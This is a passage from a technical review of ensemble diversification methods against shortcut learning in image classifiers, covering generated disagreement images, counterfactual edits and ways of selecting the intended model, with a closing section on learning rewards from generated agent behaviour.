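Fully correlated data fail the second requirement because a cow on sand has zero probability in the original data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee what the encoder does where the probability is zero. An alteration that puts real cows on sand might still work, but then the alteration would supply the missing combination.

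It is also hard to know which features an alteration leaves unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered images of seven kinds of object, with known positions, rotations and colors. The table shows how well they recovered two features from the encoder's output. For object class, the score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.14. For background color, 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none.

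| Change between the two copies | Object class | Background color |
|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Positions changed directly in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With cropping alone, the encoder captured object class very poorly. Two crops of a picture are likely to share the background color, so the encoder could match them by color without learning what the object was. Moving the object and the light in the renderer preserved both object class and background color, even though it seems similar to cropping. The crops and color distortions in standard image processing therefore don't correspond neatly to single features, and a generator's accidental changes are unlikely to correspond any more closely.

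### Many rules can disagree and all be wrong

The classifier's biases matter as well as the generator's. Without a helpful bias, disagreement among rules does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that for a disagreement set of $n$ images from two classes, there is a collection of $2n - 1$ rules in which any two agree on at most half of the images, yet none labels more than half of them correctly.

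With four images, the collection has seven rules. Here is one way to build it, with R for a right answer and W for a wrong one.

| Rule | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | R | W | W |
| B | R | W | R | W |
| C | R | W | W | R |
| D | W | W | W | W |
| E | W | W | R | R |
| F | W | R | W | R |
| G | W | R | R | W |

Any two rows match in at most two columns, so the rules are as diverse as the proposition requires, but the best rule gets only half the images right. All seven rules can also fit the training data, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit that data and still give any answers on other images. DiffDiv's 3,000 generated faces would allow 5,999 such rules, many more than its 100 ensemble members.

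The proposition guarantees that such a collection exists, not that training would find it. The rules that networks learn are not a random sample of those that fit. Benoit and colleagues found that the members trained by D-BAT and DivDis were still well aligned with their network's biases, even though the pressure to disagree could have destroyed that alignment. Disagreement training therefore tends to find another rule that the network's biases favor. This helps if the intended rule is among those favored, and Benoit and colleagues conclude that the choice of network is part of the method.

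### A good set for one network can be a bad set for another

Benoit and colleagues tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no special provision for images, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The intended rule divided the ten classes into two groups of five. They took two other rules from earlier work, one that an MLP learns more readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns more readily. They trained only on photographs where all three rules gave the same label, so each network could fit the labels using the rule it learned more readily.

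They built two disagreement sets from the remaining photographs. In each set, the intended rule always contradicted the rule one network was biased toward and agreed with the other network's rule half the time. The table gives the accuracy of D-BAT with two members, where guessing would score 50%.

| Disagreement set | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradicts the MLP's favorite rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
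| Always contradicts the ResNet-18's favorite rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each disagreement set worked well only for the network whose default rule it contradicted, and the other network's accuracy stayed close to chance. Benoit and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a network built from attention layers. As they gradually changed one disagreement set into the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily while the other's rose.

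Part of the effect comes from D-BAT's loss, which works best when the first model is wrong on every unlabeled image. A network that tends to learn a rule that is right on half of them might have done better with the DivDis loss. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to depend on the network too, but they did not test this in the experiment. In any case, designers can't judge a set of generated images without knowing which classifier will train on it.

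### If the generator and the classifier find the same features easy

Scimeca and colleagues used convolutional networks for both the generator and the classifiers, so both may learn the same features easily. This could help at first. Relying on color is the shortcut the ensemble most needs to break, and if the generator readily varies color independently of other features, its images contradict a first member that takes this shortcut.

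The problem would arise with harder features, such as shape. If the generator keeps scale and shape correlated, a second member can disagree with a color rule by using either, and will probably use scale because it is easier. A generator could also draw a clear color and an unrecognizable shape. A shape rule gives no reliable answer on such an image, so a member could disagree more easily by misusing color or by detecting that the image is artificial. The ensemble would then replace one easy feature with another without learning the hard one.

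DiffDiv's members moved from color mostly to scale, but they did the same when they disagreed on real images, so the classifiers' own bias is enough to explain that result. To test whether the generator adds to the problem, researchers could repeat the two-network experiment with generated images, using two generator designs and two classifier designs. If shared biases matter, the results should be worse when the generator and classifier have similar designs. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving ensemble members different architectures and pretraining, which might reduce the problem without changing the generator.

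### Generators that know more than the training set

Designers could instead use a generator, or part of one, already trained on other images. A large collection of photographs probably shows both cows and beaches in many settings, so a model trained on it may be able to draw a cow on sand even though the designers' own data contain no such image. But the model also learns that collection's correlations. If cows nearly always stand on grass there too, it may still rarely draw them on sand.

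Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE, shows how such knowledge can help. It begins with a frozen encoder, such as CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers $z$. A "dictionary" supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of such lists, each ideally corresponding to one feature, and $c_k$ measures how far the image lies along direction $k$. To edit the image, the method replaces $c_k$ with a new value $c_k'$:

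$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\, v_k.$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image. It reuses noise recovered from the original image, which helps preserve details missing from the encoder's output, such as the layout.

In the original version, $c_k'$ was usually $-c_k$. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) replaced this with the highest or lowest value of $c_k$ in a set of validation images. This suits the search for mixed-feature inputs, because each feature keeps an ordinary value while the combination can be new. Designers can also make edits in both directions, so they can get inputs with color 1 and shape 0 as well as color 0 and shape 1.

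Both papers correct a single classifier rather than train an ensemble. The method edits an image to change the classifier's answer, and a "teacher", either a person or another classifier, checks what the edit changed. If it changed only a shortcut, the method adds the edited image to the training set with the original image's label.

In the first paper, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training images. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.1% to 91.9% on the images of squares, but only from 74.3% to 78.3% on CelebA faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. For the squares, Bender and Morik had trained the encoder to predict the four true features of each image, so the outside knowledge was almost the answer itself. For the faces, they used CLIP without adapting it to the task. The difference in results may reflect how well each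 encoder separated the relevant features, though faces are also harder in other ways.

The later paper measures "gain", the share of the gap between the original group accuracy and 100% that the correction closes.

| Dataset | Match between shortcut and label in training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 98% | 77.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 98% | 35.5% |
| Camelyon17, tumor detection | 100% | 35.0% |

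The tumor result is the most relevant because no training image broke the correlation between the label and the hospital. The result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The encoder and the diffusion model had already learned from other tissue images, so the method did not have to find new combinations from correlated data alone. The teacher in these tests was also a classifier trained without the shortcut correlation, which designers with only correlated data would not have.

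Bender and colleagues tried having the teacher label each direction once, as shortcut or intended feature, instead of judging every edited image. In a single run on the squares, this made almost no difference. On the faces, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. They explain that the face directions separate the features less cleanly, so giving a whole direction one label means accepting some bad edits and rejecting some good ones.

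### Edits that change several things at once

Pretrained models can also tie features together. Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with an older diffusion autoencoder that moves every image in the one direction that most changes the classifier's prediction. On the blond-hair task, this direction changed hair color, gender and makeup together. Its edits produced an average gain of 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, compared with 35.5% for DiDAE. The two methods also differ in their encoders and in how far they move each image, so DiDAE's use of separate directions may not explain the whole difference.

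DiDAE's own directions can also change several features at once. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary with 6,144 directions. One direction was automatically labelled "tracks", but its edits produced a view down receding rails, often with no train car left in the picture. The classifier classified these empty tracks as freight cars. If an ensemble disagreed on such images, its members could be responding to the rails, the viewpoint or the missing car.

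Changing an image's encoding in a particular direction may also fail to change the picture as expected. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, a linear approximation of the classifier predicted that one direction would change the classifier's answer on 309 images. After generating the images, Bender and colleagues confirmed only 4 of these changes. For a planted shortcut, the fireboat's jet of water, they confirmed 92 of 444. Designers who counted edits to the encodings would therefore badly overestimate how many useful images they had.

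These edited images could serve as a disagreement set. They would not need labels, so diversification would not require the teacher, and designers could choose how many to mix with ordinary images. Designers would still have to check the edited images for unintended changes. If the dictionary lacks the intended feature, or always changes it along with a shortcut, the two rules would remain equivalent however many edits the designers made.

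## Can the intended model be chosen without deployment data?

Suppose diversification has worked, and one ensemble member classifies photographs by the animal while the other uses the ground. Designers can't tell which member is right from photographs like those in training, or from the disagreement loss, which stays the same if the members are swapped. Always choosing D-BAT's second model would be a mistake whenever the simpler rule was the intended one, so designers need extra information to choose.

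### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the heads of DivDis. Active querying spends labels where the heads differ most. For each unlabeled target input $x$, it computes

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of head $i$. A person labels the few inputs with the highest totals, usually 16, and the head that gets most of them right wins.

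Random querying instead labels a random sample of target inputs. Designers can collect these labels before training, but they waste many on pictures where the heads agree, such as a cow on grass.

Inspection needs no new labels. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, and a person checks whether each head uses the right part. On an MNIST-CIFAR training image, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. The difference was just as clear on six more images.

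Inspection is the only one of these methods that works without deployment images, but it requires the features to occupy different parts of the image. The color and shape of a heart, for example, cover the same pixels, so a color head and a shape head could produce nearly identical maps.

### How many labels it takes

On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32 labels. One label can be enough because, when two heads predict different classes for the same input in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right.

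Lee and colleagues also found that, on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 target labels had better worst-group accuracy than two fine-tuning methods with 128. One of those methods added the labeled images to the training set, and the other retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on them. DivDis had some advantage because it also trained on unlabeled target images that the other methods did not use. But choosing between two trained heads is a much smaller problem than learning a new feature, so it is plausible that DivDis needs far fewer labels.

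For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee. With $N$ heads and a gap $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best and second-best heads, the best one wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. For two heads, a gap of 50 points and 95% confidence, that is about 35 labels. An ensemble of 100 needs only about 66, but if the gap shrinks to 5 points, the number rises to about 6,600. (Confusing two members that close together would cost little, so designers could usually stop much earlier.)

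The benefit was small for a naturally occurring shortcut, the chest drains that reveal the diagnosis in X-rays. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose a head. On patients without a drain, it scored 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training and 0.5 for guessing.

### If the images are generated

A generated image of a cow on sand can replace a photograph for choosing the model if a person can see that it shows a cow. If the animal is too smeared to identify, no label is correct, and a labeler who has to choose one may guess "camel" from the sand, which would count in favor of the rule that classifies by background. Letting people answer "can't tell" would avoid some of these errors. It would help less in medicine, where a generated tissue slide might look convincing to a pathologist but comes from no patient, so no further test can check the pathologist's label.

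Active querying can also concentrate labels on the wrong images. If the generator makes 200 mixed pictures in 1,000 and the second member has learned to flip the first member's answer, the two disagree on every picture, but the second is right only on the 200 mixed ones. Sixteen labels would probably favor the first member, which uses the background everywhere. If every generated picture were mixed, they would favor the second member instead.

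Adversarially perturbed images pose a different problem because their labels favor whichever member better resists small changes, even if it isn't the intended one. If a search alters a photograph of a cow on grass until two members disagree, the photograph still looks the same to a person, who will label it "cow". That label favors the member that still answers "cow", whichever feature it uses. Suppose one member relies on fine detail in the animal's coat and the other on a broad area of green. The search will probably change the first member's answer more easily, and the label will then favor the member that uses the background. Nobody appears to have tested how often the more resistant member is the intended one.

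### DiffDiv's selection used the answers

Scimeca and colleagues tried model selection to recover some of the accuracy that DiffDiv had lost through disagreement. They kept every member that had avoided the shortcut, then added others until the selection held between 15% and 99% of the original ensemble. The table gives the range of average accuracies over the five disagreement losses.

| Dataset | Before selection | After selection | Gain in points |
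|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 76.2% to 91.6% | 86.1% to 98.0% | 6.4 to 10.2 |
| UTKFace | 75.7% to 83.7% | 77.6% to 86.8% | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| CelebA | 65.0% to 85.7% | 71.3% to 87.3% | 1.6 to 8.3 |

Some of this gain comes from dropping weak models. On UTKFace, selection raised accuracy by 2.3 points for the ensemble trained without a disagreement loss, a larger gain than for four of the five diversified ensembles.

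The larger problem is that the researchers knew which members to keep because they had already run every member through the card-sorting test, which needs labeled images that mix the features. A user without such images couldn't select the same members, and anyone who has them could use them to pick the intended member directly.

DiffDiv's selection keeps members that use any other feature instead of the shortcut, so it doesn't identify the intended model. The accuracies in the table show only that the selected members fit the training distribution better, not that the selection found the intended rule.

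### Asking people about invented behavior

Researchers who train agents have more experience with labels on generated inputs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which learns a reward model for an agent's behavior. It first trains a generative model on recorded behavior. It then searches for an invented trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, that maximizes

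$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and there are four versions of it. One seeks disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, two seek high or low predicted reward, and one seeks novelty. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats.

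ReQueST searches for inputs on which its models disagree, but it does not train them to disagree. Its four networks differ only in their random seeds, so they could all learn the same shortcut. Searching for inputs with high predicted reward can catch some shared mistakes. In a navigation task, the reward model wrongly predicted high reward for positions beyond the goal. The search generated those positions, and labeling them "neutral" corrected the error. Queries chosen for disagreement also helped, since performance fell on that task and on digit classification when Reddy and colleagues left them out. In a car-racing game, the queries with low predicted reward mattered most.

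In the navigation task, the final reward model recognized every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real trajectories were caught in it 75% of the time. But the generative models already covered the test conditions. Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation model by hand and let the queries place the agent anywhere on the map. In the digit task, the classifier's starting data contained only 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the image generator had trained on all ten digits. These experiments therefore don't show that a generator can produce what is missing from its own training data. On both tasks, when the test conditions matched the training conditions, generated queries did no better than real ones.

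The users were also simulated. For digits, the "user" was a classifier that labels any image, even one a person would find unreadable. Unrealistic queries worked best in navigation, an intermediate $\lambda$ worked best for digits, and car racing needed the most realistic setting. The racing search at first produced incomprehensible clips even when $\lambda$ was high, so Reddy and colleagues made each clip start from a real frame and constrained what could follow.

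They also suggest when a user might stop answering. The user's answers are still informative when the models disagree about a clip that a person can judge easily, but may not be when the person also finds the clip ambiguous. The same test would suit images, where the ideal query is an image that the models disagree about but human labelers agree on.

People can label generated behavior if the generator is good enough. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had contractors judge generated clips of an agent collecting apples near a cliff edge. The judging took 10 hours, but recording the behavior used to train the simulator took 160. The agent collected two of three apples on average and had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning. After the first round, the researchers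 looked for clips with high or low predicted reward, so the study isn't evidence about disagreement queries. They also assume that people can recognize unsafe states, and they expect this to become harder as systems become more capable.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The closest match to disagreement among all the rules that fit the data is EARS, from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. EARS describes each imagined trajectory by its totals on a few named features, such as infections and the strictness of a lockdown, and asks which of two trajectories is better. One version considers every set of feature weights $w$ that fits the answers so far. For trajectories with totals $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, it finds the smallest and largest possible values of

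$$w^{\top}(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2).$$

If one is negative and the other positive, some weights favor each trajectory, and the pair is worth asking about.

Suppose that in every comparison answered so far, the two features rose together. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ then both fit the answers. If two options differ by $(1, -1)$ in their features, their difference in reward is $+1$ under the first weights and $-1$ under the second, so asking about that pair would distinguish them. Because this search covers all the consistent weights instead of a few trained networks, simplicity bias can't make it miss one. This is possible only because the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model has already named.

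In one test, a language model answered the questions using a realistic written description of the goals. On an insulin-dosing task, the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly. On one traffic task, it was −0.03, compared with 0.27 for the directly written reward function. No people answered questions in these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could reason about trajectories that may be physically impossible.

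*PRIMT* (2025) also replaces the human check. It slightly edits a preferred trajectory and keeps the edit only if a language model rates the result as worse. This requires fewer human labels, but if the language model misinterprets the task, the resulting errors would pass straight into the training data.

A person can also give a sensible answer that teaches the wrong thing. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of a faulty simulator that lets an agent pass through walls. Someone asked which trajectory is better may choose the impossible one because it reaches the goal faster. The paper proposes asking which trajectory is more physically believable and using the answers to correct the simulator. Designers who use generated images could similarly ask whether a picture is believable before asking what it shows.

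Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with real users in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. When they reran ReQueST on car racing, its best model needed 75 generated clips, and the person waited about 242 minutes for the computer to make them. They then had the person drive inside the learned simulator, which took 5 minutes and produced more varied clips. The resulting agent scored somewhat higher than the ReQueST agent, though the difference was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$), and it left the road about as often.

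DROPJ asks people to compare clips and to say whether each is safe. It worked fairly well when up to 10% of the answers on safety-critical comparisons were wrong, but broke down above 15%. This is a concern for any method that asks people to label unclear generated inputs.

The reward model seems to have learned a shortcut even though people had correctly answered 500 comparisons of simulated clips. The car drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the color of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate gray with road and green with grass. The simulator had learned from tracks with those colors, so people comparing its clips had little chance to distinguish staying on the road from staying on gray.
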